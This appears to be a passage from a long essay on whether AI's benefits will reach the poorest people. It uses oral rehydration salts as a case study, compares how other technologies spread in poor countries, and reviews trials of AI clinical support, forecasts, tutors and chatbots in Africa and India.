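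A dedicated fund for diarrhoea might help, as one did for malaria, but many health experts would oppose it. When FSG asked how well a campaign for diarrhoea alone would work, the average rating was 2.6 out of 5. People feared that a separate programme for every disease would pull staff and money away from ordinary clinics. They preferred to give diarrhoea higher priority within existing child health programmes, although it had more or less been part of those programmes since the 1990s.

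The money is missing partly because responsibility is divided. WHO writes guidelines, UNICEF fills gaps in supply, donors choose their own causes, and health ministries have many other diseases to treat. Each can do its own job reasonably well while most children with diarrhoea go without the full treatment. In 1991 WHO and UNICEF set a goal of 80% coverage with oral rehydration. The world missed that goal and later missed the targets for 2025. The target for 2030 is 70%, and no minister or agency head is likely to lose their job if the world misses it.

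People with HIV made it politically risky to ignore them, and Grant used his position to keep diarrhoea in front of heads of state. Without either kind of pressure, a treatment can go unfunded for decades even when the world could easily afford it. New wealth alone does not change this. Money promised by AI companies would help with problems like diarrhoea only if someone chose to spend it on them.

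### The aid cuts of 2025

Funding that depends on a few governments can also disappear quickly. The United States froze most of its foreign aid in January 2025 and that July closed USAID, which had paid for much of the campaign against diarrhoea in the 1980s. The remaining programmes moved to the State Department. Britain announced in February 2025 that it would cut its aid from 0.5% to 0.3% of national income by 2027.

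Daniella Cavalcanti and colleagues estimated in *The Lancet* in 2025 that the American cuts could cause about 14 million extra deaths by 2030, including 4.5 million among children under five. They compared death rates in 133 countries between 2001 and 2021 with the amount of USAID money each country received, adjusting for other differences between the countries. They then projected how many more people would die if most of that money went away. Their plausible range for the total was about 8 million to 20 million.

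The estimate for children works out at roughly 800,000 extra deaths a year, more than twice the number who now die of diarrhoea. It could be too high if USAID tended to spend more in countries where health was already improving for other reasons, because statistical adjustments may not fully correct for this. The toll would also be lower if other donors or the countries themselves replaced some of the money. That deaths would rise is much less doubtful than the size of the increase, since USAID paid directly for medicines and staff that people relied on.

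Donors did not record spending on diarrhoea treatment separately, so nobody can say how much of the lost money would have gone to it. The cuts also threaten the data on who gets treated, because USAID supported many of the national household surveys that measure ORS coverage until the US government cut off that support in early 2025.

Those surveys matter for holding governments to account. Rosinski and colleagues interviewed 21 experts about publishing a scorecard that would compare countries' progress against diarrhoea. Twelve thought low scores would push health ministries and others to act, and the experts ranked ORS coverage first among the measures it should include. African leaders already had a similar scorecard for malaria, which heads of state reviewed twice a year. A scorecard for diarrhoea would need regular new surveys, and several experts said the existing data were already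 inadequate.

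## Which technologies have reached the poorest, and is oral rehydration a fair test?

ORS is only one technology. A defender of the diffusion assumption could cite a more encouraging one, such as the mobile phone, and a pessimist could cite electricity. Whether ORS is a fair test depends on how it compares with other technologies poor people could use, and on which of them AI's benefits would resemble.

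### Vaccines

The smallpox vaccine is the most complete success. Edward Jenner tested it in 1796, yet in 1967 the disease was still killing around two million people a year, nearly all of them in poor countries. That year WHO began an intensive eradication campaign, and the last natural case occurred in Somalia ten years later. The campaign cost about $300 million, of which the affected countries paid roughly two-thirds and donors the rest.

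Smallpox was unusually easy to eradicate. One dose protected a person for years, and the freeze-dried vaccine survived hot weather. Patients had an obvious rash and caught the disease only from other people, so teams could find an outbreak and vaccinate the people around it without reaching the whole population. Rich countries also had a selfish reason to help, because eradication would let them stop vaccinating their own children. Donors have no such incentive with diarrhoea, because many different germs cause it and nobody expects to eradicate them all.

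Routine childhood vaccines are a closer comparison. Doctors in rich countries were using the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis (DTP) by the late 1940s. When WHO set up its immunisation programme in 1974, fewer than 5% of children in developing countries were getting the basic vaccines. UNICEF's *Global childhood immunization coverage inches forward despite conflict and hesitancy* (2026) reports that 85% of the world's infants had all three doses of DTP in 2025, while 13.5 million infants had no vaccine.

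UNICEF promoted vaccines and oral rehydration together in the 1980s. Over that decade, the share of infants vaccinated against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis rose from about one in five to three in four, while use of oral rehydration stalled near a third.

Part of this difference comes from what the surveys count. A child needs three visits to complete the DTP course. With almost 1.7 billion bouts of diarrhoea a year among some 650 million young children, the average child has about 13 bouts before the age of five, and ORS coverage depends on how each one is treated. If surveys asked whether a child had ever had ORS, the figure would be far higher. But ORS is also harder to deliver, because diarrhoea starts without warning and the parent has to act within hours, whereas a health worker can plan a vaccination day months ahead.

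Even vaccines have not reached everyone. Global DTP coverage has barely changed since 2009, according to an announcement republished by allAfrica. More than half of the children who have received no vaccines live in fragile or conflict-affected places, which have only about a third of the world's children.

Much of the money for vaccines in poor countries comes through Gavi, an international partnership that started in 2000. Gavi's *Strong progress in lower-income countries underscores need for sustained investment in immunisation* (2026) reports that 88% of infants in the 57 countries it supports got a first dose of the DTP vaccine in 2025. It also describes the malaria vaccine rollout as the fastest routine rollout in Gavi's history, with more than 59 million doses delivered since 2023. At four doses per child, that is enough for about 15 million children. Gavi has a shortfall in its 2026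 to 2030 budget, which it expects to hurt the malaria programme.

Covid-19 vaccines are the best example of very fast invention. Regulators approved the first ones in December 2020, less than a year after scientists identified the virus, and COVAX, an international vaccine-sharing scheme, delivered its first doses to Ghana two months later. But rich countries had bought most of the early supply, and India, which was due to make many of COVAX's doses, restricted exports during its own outbreak. COVAX hoped to deliver two billion doses in 2021 but delivered fewer than half. After a year, about three-quarters of people in rich countries had received a dose, compared with about a tenth in low-income countries.

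Covid-19 vaccine doses became plentiful in 2022, but by then many people in low-income countries no longer saw the disease as a serious threat. Coverage there levelled off at around a third, and because the vaccines arrived a year late, these countries missed much of their benefit.

### HIV drugs

Drug combinations that reliably keep people with HIV alive date from 1996, but at first they were far too expensive for poor countries. The Scientist reported that in 2001 Cipla, an Indian manufacturer, offered to sell a three-drug treatment for $350 a year to the charity Médecins Sans Frontières and for $600 to governments.

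Cheap drugs did not immediately lead to wide treatment. *Big drops in the cost of antiretroviral medicines* (2021), from the United Nations programme on HIV (UNAIDS), puts the price in low- and middle-income countries at about $1,200 in 2003, two years after Cipla's offer. Large numbers of people got treatment only once the Global Fund and PEPFAR were paying for it, and about eight million were taking the drugs by the end of 2011. By 2018, most standard combinations cost less than $100 a year in Sub-Saharan Africa.

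UNAIDS's *Global HIV statistics* (2026) reports that 32.1 million of the 41.0 million people with HIV, or 78%, were on treatment in 2025. Of the comparisons with ORS, this is the hardest to reconcile with the view that ORS fell short simply because poor people are too hard to reach. A packet of ORS costs less than 17 cents in Ugandan shops, whereas HIV patients have to keep going back to a clinic.

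The comparison slightly favours HIV programmes because the 78% includes patients in rich countries, and because HIV in Africa is more common in towns, where clinics are closer. UNAIDS (2026) also reports that almost half of children with HIV were not getting the drugs, a much higher share than among adults.

Lenacapavir, a newer HIV drug that prevents infection when injected twice a year, has only begun to spread. American regulators approved it for prevention in June 2025. By the end of March 2026 it had reached just over 6,000 people in five African countries, according to Positively Positive (2026), a Canadian HIV website. UNAIDS estimates that 20 million people need preventive HIV drugs.

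### Phones, seeds and electricity

Companies sold mobile phones across Sub-Saharan Africa because they could make money from poor customers. Under Development, a blog on development policy, notes that fewer than one adult in fifty had a landline in much of the region, yet mobile networks reached roughly half of the region's adults within two decades. A basic phone can cost as little as $8 in Kenya, and customers buy call credit in tiny amounts.

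Phones also brought mobile money. M-Pesa, a Kenyan service launched in 2007 that lets people send and store money by phone, is one of the best-known successes of market-led technology in Africa. It started with a small British aid grant but soon paid for itself through fees. Under Development cites an estimate that M-Pesa lifted 194,000 households out of poverty, or about 2% of Kenya's total, with the largest gains among the poorest. Rethink Priorities adds that it helped families get through bad times, though the evidence that it raised productivity is weaker.

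High-yield wheat and rice spread quickly in Asia from the 1960s. American foundations paid for much of the plant breeding, and governments subsidised fertiliser and irrigation. Farmers could see the bigger crop in a neighbour's field and save seed from their own harvest. India imported its first large shipment of the new wheat in 1966, and about ten years later high-yield varieties covered most of the country's wheat land.

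Africa got much less from these seeds. Its farmers had less irrigation and relied more on crops that early breeders had neglected, such as cassava and millet. By the late 1990s, modern varieties covered about four-fifths of the land under major food crops in Asia and roughly a quarter in Sub-Saharan Africa. Under Development cites a review of studies, which found that inequality rose between farms and between regions even where the seeds spread.

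Household electricity has spread even more slowly, and a Kenyan experiment helps explain why. Lee, Miguel and Wolfram (2019), in *Experimental Evidence on the Economics of Rural Electrification*, studied 150 rural communities that already had a power line nearby. A connection cost a household $398, although the national utility estimated that supplying one cost $1,435. The researchers offered randomly chosen groups of households a lower price. A 57% discount, to about $171, raised the share of households that connected by less than 25 percentage points.

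The researchers then surveyed the families about 16 and 32 months after connection and found no meaningful gains in income, health or children's test scores. They estimate that the connections were worth about a fifth of their construction cost. According to the Center for Global Development's *Cutting Through the Noise*, connected families spent around $2 a month on power, enough for basic lighting or a fan, and could not afford the appliances that might have helped them earn more.

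The experiment shows that a technology can do little for people who lack its complements, the other things they need to make it useful. But it does not settle how valuable electricity is in general. Because the discount was temporary, families who wanted power but could not raise the money in time appear not to have valued it. Power cuts and bureaucracy also discouraged people, and some benefits may take longer than three years to appear. Studies elsewhere have reached conflicting conclusions.

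The study also allows a comparison between electricity and phones in the same families, with the same incomes. Among households that got no discount, 5% had electricity and 85% had a mobile phone. A phone was cheap, worked on the first day and needed no engineer.

Kenya's government electrified places where it paid the full cost. By June 2014, it reported power in 89% of the rural schools, clinics and markets on its electrification list, while only 32% of households nationwide had a connection.

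The table sets these cases beside ORS. The times are rough.

| Technology | First used | Reach | Time to reach half of those who could use it | Main payer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallpox vaccine | 1796 | Disease eradicated by 1977 | Well over a century | Affected countries, with donors |
| DTP vaccine | 1940s | 88% of infants in Gavi countries had a first dose (2025) | About 40 years | Governments and donors |
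| Covid-19 vaccines | 2020 | About a third of people in low-income countries | Not reached | Donors |
| HIV drug combinations | 1996 | 78% of people with HIV worldwide (2025) | About 20 years | Donors and governments |
| Mobile phones | 1973 | About half of adults in Sub-Saharan Africa | About 20 years after networks arrived | Customers |
| High-yield seeds | 1960s | Four-fifths of land in Asia, a quarter in Sub-Saharan Africa (late 1990s) | 10 to 20 years in Asia | Foundations, governments and farmers |
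| Household electricity | 1882 | About half of people in Sub-Saharan Africa | About 140 years | Governments and households |
| ORS | 1968 | 42% of sick children in the poorest fifth of households (2022) | Not reached | Families, governments and donors |

### Earlier arrival, lighter use

*If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) covers 25 inventions from the last two centuries, including spinning machines, fertiliser and the internet, in 139 countries. It separates the adoption lag, which is the time between an invention and its arrival in a country, from how intensively the country then uses it.

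They estimated both from how each country's use of a new technology grew over time. Use usually rises steeply at first and then more slowly. A country that starts late has a similar curve shifted to the right, and a country that uses the technology less has a curve shifted down.

Adoption lags have shrunk almost everywhere, and fastest outside the West. Comin and Mestieri calculate a trend in which an invention from 1820 took about 37 years to reach a Western country and 79 years to reach a non-Western one. For an invention from 1983, the figures are about 11 and 14 years. Comin (2016) writes that mobile phones and the internet reached rich and poor countries only a few years apart.

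But the gap in use has widened. The same calculation implies that non-Western countries used inventions from 1820 about 55% as intensively as Western countries did, and inventions from 1983 about 24% as intensively. These figures already adjust for richer economies buying more of everything.

A technology counts as having arrived in these data once anyone in the country uses it, which may mean a few offices in the capital. The data mostly end around 2000, before phones became common in African villages, so the gap for recent inventions may have narrowed since. The only medical technologies in the sample are transplants and heart surgery.

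ORS nevertheless fits the pattern well: it arrived quickly in a poor country but has spread slowly since. Researchers first tested it in what is now Bangladesh, yet half a century later most children with diarrhea worldwide still don't get it. If transformative AI spreads the same way, people in every capital could have it almost at once while most villagers get little from it.

### Do richer families always come first?

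The best-known theory of how new health measures spread within a country is the inverse equity hypothesis, which Cesar Victora and colleagues proposed in 2000. It holds that richer families take up a new measure first, so the gap between rich and poor widens. Once nearly all the rich have it, their coverage can hardly rise further, and the poor start to catch up.

Victora, Joseph and colleagues tested this in *The Inverse Equity Hypothesis* (2018), using 286 surveys of where women gave birth in 89 low- and middle-income countries. The gap between rich and poor was widest when about half of all births in a country took place in a clinic or hospital. Below that level, the richest fifth of households were far ahead of everyone else. Above about 60%, the poorest fifth usually lagged behind everyone else.

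Ghana went through most of this cycle. *Trends and inequalities in health facility deliveries among women of reproductive age* reports that the gap in facility births between the richest and poorest fifths was 61 percentage points in 1993, 70 in 2003 and 26 in 2022. Its figures imply that about 46% of all births took place in a health facility in 2003, when the gap was widest.

Ethiopia is still in the earlier phase. According to *Levels, Trends, and Inequalities in Using Institutional Delivery Services*, the share of births in a health facility rose from 23% to 78% among the richest fifth and from under 1% to 14% among the poorest. The gap nearly tripled in percentage points, although the poorest women were much better off than before. The poor can therefore benefit for a long time before they begin to catch up.

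Richer families get most forms of care more often. In *Are the poorest poor being left behind?*, Barros, Wehrmeister and colleagues (2020) combined eight measures of care for mothers and children, including vaccines and ORS, in 83 countries. Median coverage was 75% among the richest tenth of households and 59% among the poorest tenth. Coverage varied much more between countries among the poor than among the rich. It also rose less with income than one might expect. On the researchers' trend line, a household with $680 a year has coverage of 45%, and one with $15,000 has 68%.

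ORS is an exception to the hypothesis. Leventhal, Crochemore-Silva and colleagues (2021), in *Delivery channels and socioeconomic inequalities in coverage*, compared 18 health measures in 36 countries, and two malaria measures in the 21 of them with malaria. The median gap in coverage between the top and bottom of the wealth scale was 46.7 points for births in a facility and 9.4 points for ORS. Leventhal and colleagues point out that such gaps tend to look small when hardly anyone has a treatment. This may explain the small gap in Afghanistan, where *Equity of maternal and child health services in Afghanistan* reports ORS coverage of only 22% and a gap of 13.5 points. But worldwide, a little under half of children with diarrhoea get ORS, and the hypothesis predicts the widest gap at about that level of coverage.

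One reason may be that doctors developed ORS for poor people. *Building capacity for health equity analysis in the WHO South-East Asia Region* describes the hypothesis as applying to measures not designed with equity in mind. Leventhal and colleagues also found smaller gaps for care that health workers can deliver near people's homes, though they admit their grouping of measures is somewhat arbitrary. A less encouraging possibility is that richer parents more often take their children to private providers, who sell them antibiotics instead of ORS.

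Most of poor people's richer neighbours don't use ORS either, so the poor are not simply waiting their turn, and there is no obvious reason to expect the gap to close with time alone.

### What helps a technology spread

Each of the technologies that spread widely among poor people had someone with a lasting reason to bring it to them. Phones had sellers who could profit from poor customers. Smallpox vaccination, childhood vaccines and HIV drugs had organised backers with money. ORS had such a backer in the 1980s but largely lost it, and its profit margins have always been thin.

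A technology with a backer can still fail. COVAX had billions of dollars but could not get doses when people most wanted them. Kenya's government subsidised household electricity but still left each family to pay $398. Support seems to work best when it covers the last step, where the user would otherwise have to pay or make a special effort.

A technology also reaches more people if they have to act only a few times. Many drop out when more visits are needed. Each year, 7.3 million infants get a first DTP dose but never get a measles vaccine. HIV drugs are an apparent exception because patients take them daily, but clinics keep a record of each patient and can notice when someone stops coming. With ORS, parents have to act again at every bout of diarrhoea, and usually nobody checks what they did.

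People keep using a technology more readily when they can see the benefit. Phone calls go through, new wheat varieties produce bigger harvests, and HIV drugs can get someone near death back to work. Vaccines have no visible benefit on the day, but parents only have to accept them when a health worker offers. Oral rehydration solution (ORS) is at a greater disadvantage because parents have to mix and give it themselves while the diarrhoea continues as before.

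The need for a skilled person has a less predictable effect on a technology's spread. It usually slows it, as with hospital births, and ORS avoids that problem because any parent can mix it. But it can also help, because a vaccinator is responsible for giving each dose. No one has the job of giving ORS, and the providers many parents consult have other things to sell.

ORS therefore does badly on repetition, visible benefit, profit and, since the 1990s, organised support. Its main advantage is that it needs no skilled help. This is a plausible explanation for its slow spread, but comparing eight famous technologies can't prove it, because anyone who already knows which ones succeeded can find features to match.

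### Is ORS too hard a test, or too easy?

The argument that ORS is too hard a test rests on these handicaps. Its coverage figures are also lower because they include mild cases. A single-dose malaria vaccine designed by AI would avoid most of the handicaps. It would not depend on a parent's decision each time a child fell ill, and Gavi already exists to buy it. Childhood vaccines would be a better guide to how such a product would spread, and their record is much more encouraging.

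Oral rehydration salts (ORS) have advantages that few new products share. They cost cents, have no patent, need no refrigerator or electricity, and do little harm if a parent gives them unnecessarily. A new cancer drug might need a scan, a specialist and months of hospital visits. If anything, ORS is too easy a test of whether products like that would reach the poorest.

Coverage of ORS also looks fairly typical beside that of other treatments for sick children. *Assessing coverage of interventions for reproductive, maternal, newborn, child, and adolescent health*, a review of progress in low- and middle-income countries, identifies the treatment of childhood illness as one of the areas with larger coverage gaps. Across the countries with malaria that Leventhal and colleagues studied, a median of less than 22% of children with fever got a malaria drug. The true shortfall is smaller than this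 suggests, because many fevers have other causes.

Oral rehydration is a fair test for treatments that families must seek out and use each time someone is ill. It understates how widely vaccines and cheap services on phones people already own can spread, and overstates the reach of anything that needs a hospital or a new power line. AI might produce all of these, so no single case can represent its benefits as a whole.

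The comparison is more useful for judging timing. Amodei guessed that perhaps half of AI's health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years. No health technology in the table reached half of its potential users within ten years of being invented. The times are shorter when counted from the start of serious funding. DTP vaccination reached half of the world's infants about 12 years after WHO set up its programme, and HIV treatment reached half of patients about 14 years after the Global Fund began.

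So his timetable is a little faster than the best health campaigns have managed, and the funding would have to start as soon as the treatments existed. Covid-19 is the one recent case where funding started that early. Governments and charities set up COVAX before there was a vaccine to buy, but three years after the first approvals, about two-thirds of people in low-income countries had not had a dose.

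## How far do today's AI tools reach poor people, and do they help?

Measured by how soon they arrive in a country, AI chatbots have spread faster than any of the older technologies. In most poor countries, anyone with a web browser could use a chatbot within months of its release, which would count as arrival under Comin and Mestieri's method. But to use one, a farmer in a village needs a phone, a signal, money for data and software that works in the local language.

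### Who can get online

The newest official figures come from the International Telecommunication Union (2026), the UN agency for digital technologies. It estimates that 6.3 billion people use the internet, or 76% of the world's population, and that 2 billion do not. The gap between rich and poor countries is very wide:

| | High-income countries | Low-income countries |
|---|---|---|
| People who use the internet | 93% | 32% |
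| People aged 10 and over who own a mobile phone | Over 95% | 57% |
| People within range of a 5G signal | 86% | 4% |
| Monthly data per mobile broadband subscription | 20 GB | 3.4 GB |

Internet use among the extreme poor in low-income countries is probably well below 32%. Most of them live in the countryside, and only 63% of rural people worldwide are online, compared with 82% of people in towns.

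Missing networks explain little of this. As with ORS, most people who go without live near a supply. In September 2026 GSMA, the trade body for mobile operators, reported that 3.4 billion people do not use mobile internet and that 3.1 billion of them live within range of a signal. Its total is higher than the UN agency's because GSMA counts people as online only if they use a mobile device of their own. In Africa, networks cover 92% of people but only 28% use mobile internet on their own device, according to Telecompaper's *GSMA highlights 64% mobile internet usage gap in Africa*.

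The biggest barrier in GSMA's surveys is the price of a phone, followed by a lack of digital skills. At the end of 2025, the cheapest type of internet phone cost the poorest fifth of people in low- and middle-income countries 44% of a month's income, and 76% in Sub-Saharan Africa. At 76%, a household saving a tenth of its income would need almost eight months to buy one.

Demand for AI is now making smartphones more expensive. Data centres use the same kinds of memory chips as phones, and GSMA reports that the price of memory more than doubled from the third quarter of 2025 to early 2026, then rose by another 80% to 90% in the following quarter. Memory therefore costs at least 3.6 times as much as before. GSMA had estimated that almost 1.6 billion people who live within range of a signal but are offline could afford a $30 smartphone. It no longer considers that price achievable. GSMA's members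 profit when more people go online, so it has a reason to press chip makers for help, but the price increases are real.

People also have to pay for data. In the least developed countries, a basic monthly data plan typically costs 6.1% of average income, about three times the international target of 2%. Someone who earns half the average would spend about 12% of their income on the same plan.

Lack of electricity is a smaller obstacle for phone users than for clinics. About 600 million people in Sub-Saharan Africa have no electricity at home, according to Under Development, but many own phones and charge them elsewhere. Clinics have fewer ways to work around a lack of power. Fewer than half of the region's health facilities have a reliable supply, according to Devex's *GenAI for global health*, an opinion piece by staff of two health organisations.

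Women are less likely than men to be online. In low- and middle-income countries, 810 million women do not use mobile internet, compared with 595 million men, according to GSMA's *810 million women still not using mobile internet*. This limits how much a chatbot could help with childhood illness, because mothers usually look after sick children.

People without smartphones could use AI by voice over ordinary phone calls. The Center for Global Development describes a service, tested by the company Viamo, that lets people call from a basic phone and ask questions aloud. In Kenya, three hours of talk time cost less than $1. According to the same post, companies will probably neglect such services without support from donors, because internet products are easier to make money from.

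### Who uses AI

Anthropic publishes an index of where people use its chatbot, Claude. It divides each country's share of Claude use by its share of population, so a country with average use per person scores 1. *Under Development* gives scores of 4.6 for Singapore, 0.27 for India and 0.2 for Nigeria. The average person in Singapore therefore uses Claude about 23 times as much as the average Nigerian.

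Microsoft found a smaller gap when it estimated how many people use any generative AI tool. It put the share at about 25% of working-age people in the "Global North" and 14% in the "Global South" in the second half of 2025. Counting users makes the gap look smaller than measuring how much people use AI, because someone who asks one question a month counts as much as a programmer who uses AI all day. The "Global South" also includes many middle-income countries, where most people live well above the World Bank's poverty line.

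These figures are a weak guide to AI use among the poorest people. An index based on one company's product misses people who use another. It also misses those who benefit from AI without using it themselves, such as a patient whose nurse consults a chatbot or a farmer who gets an AI forecast by text message. National averages also don't show who the users are within a country, so Nigeria's score would be the same if every Claude user there were a graduate in Lagos.

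Usage data also cannot show whether AI does people any good. Field trials can, and the best one so far took place in Kenya.

### A second opinion in Nairobi

Penda Health runs a chain of private clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of medical training and a supervised year of practice. Penda worked with OpenAI on a tool called AI Consult, which checks the officer's notes during the visit.

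The officer types into an electronic patient record as usual. At each step, such as recording symptoms or choosing a medicine, the software sends the notes to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. A green mark means the model found no problem, and a yellow one comes with advice the officer may ignore. A red alert stays on the screen until the officer acknowledges it.

Penda chose this design after trying an earlier version in which officers had to click a button to get advice. They did so in only about 60% of visits, and the new version runs automatically. Timing also mattered, because advice was awkward to act on once an officer had explained the treatment to the patient.

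*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without an AI decision-support tool at 15 clinics. Doctors who read a sample of the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. The tool prevented a treatment error in about one visit in 14. These figures imply that the doctors found a treatment error in more than half of the visits without AI, so they must have applied a strict standard.

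However, the reviewers judged written notes, and the tool prompts officers to write better ones, so some of the improvement may have been in the notes rather than the care. When staff phoned patients afterwards, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Employees of Penda and OpenAI led the study.

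A later trial, led by outside researchers, used patients' health as its main outcome. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult. They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025 and checked whether treatment had failed within 14 days.

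Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. But the groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. At one clinic, officers with AI saw 329 of the 353 patients. After adjusting for such differences, the researchers estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, with a plausible range from 45% lower to 8% higher. The tool might prevent as many as 13 failures per 1,000 patients, or cause one extra.

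The trial therefore rules out a large benefit to patients over two weeks, but not a modest one. Most primary clinic patients get better anyway, so any added benefit is hard to detect. Measuring an effect on deaths or hospital stays would take more than 100,000 patients.

The notes did improve again, and expert reviewers were more likely to agree that the diagnosis and treatment plan were appropriate when the officer had AI. Patients in the AI group also spent about 15 cents less on antibiotics, while the model cost 4 cents per patient, not counting the record system and the staff who keep the tool running.

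### Good advice that clinicians did not follow

Agweyu and colleagues asked experts to review 1,000 of the red alerts. The experts rated 92% as safe and appropriate, or mostly so, and 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. But officers fully followed the advice in only 20% of cases, partly followed it in 57%, and did not follow it in 23%. The experts thought the officer's choice about how far to follow the advice was unjustified in 72% of cases.

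Among patients with a fever, 76% in the AI group and 79% in the control group got antibiotics, with no clear difference between the groups. This looks much like the know-do gap in treating diarrhoea, except that here the right answer was on the screen during the visit. The researchers suggest that the habit of giving antibiotics for fever may be too ingrained for the advice to change, although the study also had few patients with fever.

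Other problems arose outside the consultation. Officers classed about half of the adults they assessed for diabetes as at risk, but tested only 5% or 6% of that at-risk group, whether or not they used AI.

Today's models are much more capable than GPT-4o and might notice problems that it missed, which a review of its alerts would not reveal. But the experts already considered 92% of the alerts sound, so more accurate alerts could add only a little unless officers acted on more of them.

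It was also hard to show an improvement at Penda's clinics because they were already unusually good. In 2019 and 2020, Penda introduced simple automatic reminders that didn't use AI, along with other efforts to improve quality. Within a year, the share of care that followed national guidelines rose from 40% to over 90%. A clinic without such a system might gain more from AI Consult, but it might also be unable to use the tool, which depends on electronic records. Under Development cites a 2024 survey in Bangladesh in which only 5% of doctors kept patient records digitally and more than half kept them on paper.

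A two-week follow-up would also miss some important benefits. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer named Njeri who heard an unusual sound in a baby's chest. She says she would have sent him home if AI Consult had not prompted her to refer him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect and started him on medicine. The baby may still need surgery. The same alert would have helped a family much less if they lived far from a heart specialist or could not pay one.

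Probably few of the trial's patients were among the poorest. They lived in or near a capital city and used private clinics. Patients in the control group spent an average of $3.85 on antibiotics alone, more than the value of everything a person at the World Bank's poverty line consumes in a day.

### Monsoon forecasts for Indian farmers

AI has reached far more poor people through weather forecasts. In May and June 2025, India's agriculture ministry texted about 38 million farmers in 13 states to tell them when the monsoon was likely to arrive. Precision Development's *Monsoon onset forecast dissemination to farmers in India Kharif 2025* reports that the messages went out two to four weeks ahead, in time for farmers to change their plans for the main growing season.

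The monsoon's start date matters because many farmers depend on rain. Farmers who sow after an early shower may lose their seedlings if a dry spell follows, but waiting too long shortens the growing season. In 2025 the monsoon began early and then stalled, and the system correctly predicted the dry period.

The forecast service avoids most of the barriers to using chatbots. A text message works on a basic phone, costs the farmer nothing, and requires no skill except reading. The government already had the farmers' phone numbers, and they receive the forecast without having to ask for it.

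An accurate forecast makes farmers better off only if they believe it, act on it and earn more as a result. Researchers randomised the order in which areas of one state, Odisha, got the forecasts, which were delivered partly through recorded phone calls. They have not yet published the effect on harvests or incomes.

Earlier trials of ordinary forecasts had mixed results. The Innovation Commission (2025), a group based at the University of Chicago, describes one in which farmers spent 34% more on preparing their crops if the forecast predicted a longer rainy season than they had expected, and cut back if it predicted a shorter one. But in Maharashtra, farmers who got weather and market information by text did not change their behaviour. A trial in Colombia found that farmers saved about $103 each on labour, though the estimate was imprecise.

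Michael Kremer, an economist who co-directs the group that produced the Indian forecasts, says in the University of Chicago's *Artificial intelligence is helping Indian farmers adapt to climate change* that the forecasts likely generate more than $100 for farmers for each dollar the government spends. This is a projection, and Kremer has a stake in the project. It could be right even if each farmer gained little, because text messages are cheap. If reaching a farmer cost five cents, an average gain of $5 would return $100 per dollar spent.

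Some farmers will also benefit less from the forecast. A farmer who cannot borrow money for seed may be unable to act on a forecast of good rain, and a landless labourer has no land to plant. Indian agricultural scientists quoted in *India's AI monsoon predictions inspire investment* want the messages to include soil moisture, heat stress and advice for each stage of the crop. That would make the messages more useful, but also longer and harder to follow.

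### Tutors and business advisers

The most encouraging trials of AI have been in schools. In *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues (2025) tested a six-week after-school programme in Benin City, Nigeria. First-year senior secondary students practised English with Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot that ran on GPT-4, while teachers supervised. Their English scores rose by 0.23 standard deviations compared with students randomly assigned to a control group, which would move an average student ahead of about 59% of the class.

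The control group had no extra lessons, so the trial cannot separate the effect of the chatbot from that of more time on English with a teacher in the room. Students who were already doing well gained most. Many of the poorest children in Nigeria never reach senior secondary school, and those who do may attend one without computers.

Henkel and colleagues (2024) studied about 1,000 pupils at 11 schools in Ghana. Some of them spent an hour a week using Rori, a maths tutor on WhatsApp, in addition to their normal lessons. After eight months, their scores had improved by 0.37 standard deviations more than those of the other pupils.

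The Center for Global Development hopes that AI could also tutor children by voice. It points to an experiment in Botswana during the Covid-19 pandemic, when teachers rang pupils at home for 15 to 20 minutes a week and texted them maths problems. After eight weeks and about three hours of calls, the children had learned a good deal. But they may have worked harder because a teacher would ring back, and nobody knows whether they would do the same for a machine.

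In an earlier trial in Kenya, Otis, Clarke and colleagues gave about half of 640 small-business entrepreneurs, chosen at random, access to a GPT-4 business adviser on WhatsApp (*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*). The others got a standard business guide. Over five months, the adviser had no effect on average revenue or profit, but businesses that had been doing well did about 15% better with it, and those that had been struggling did about 8% worse.

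Both groups used the adviser. The researchers' best explanation is that struggling owners asked about harder problems, where general advice was less useful or even harmful. A newer model might give them better answers, but some of their problems, such as too few customers or no money to invest, are not caused by a lack of advice. Under Development similarly notes that programmes teaching farmers better methods often raise their knowledge without reliably raising their profits.

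### A chatbot alongside cash in Rwanda

These trials mostly involved people who already had a business, a school place or a clinic nearby. GiveDirectly, a charity that gives money to people in extreme poverty, describes its chatbot pilot in rural Rwanda in *The robots work at night* (2026). It gave people access to a version of ChatGPT on WhatsApp alongside its usual one-off payment of about $1,000, and let them ask the chatbot almost anything.

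Between November 2025 and April 2026, 832 people sent the AI advice service 21,169 messages, voice notes, photos and menu choices, or about one per person per week. Use was highest in the late morning, in mid-afternoon and around nine at night. One recipient said "The robots work at night" to explain the appeal of having advice available at any hour.

People asked the chatbot about GiveDirectly's programme and about business, as GiveDirectly had expected, but they also asked about marriage, untrustworthy neighbours and how to avoid being cheated by livestock traders. One asked why their child coughed at night. Some preferred the chatbot to a person because they could ask about private matters without being judged, although GiveDirectly tells users that its staff may review the conversations.

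The pilot shows that very poor people can find uses for a general chatbot. How many would use one if offered is less clear, because GiveDirectly gives 832 as both the number of people offered the chatbot and the number who used it. Most of them already used WhatsApp, and all were due a payment worth many times the price of a phone, so access was easier for them than for most people in extreme poverty.

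The pilot also doesn't show that the chatbot made anyone healthier or richer. GiveDirectly describes what people asked, but has not measured what they did with the answers. It writes in *What 21,000 WhatsApp messages reveal about AI utility* that it will first test different instructions for the chatbot, then compare people who get cash with people who get cash and the chatbot. It has promised not to expand the service unless people's economic position measurably improves. The comparison won't show whether people would have gained more from a slightly larger payment than from the chatbot.

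### Languages, X-rays and skin

The Rwandan pilot also ran into technical problems. The chatbot worked unevenly in Kinyarwanda, the main local language. Voice notes were slow and unreliable, which mattered most to people who could not read well. The chatbot also had much more information about Kigali, the capital, than about the villages where the users lived.

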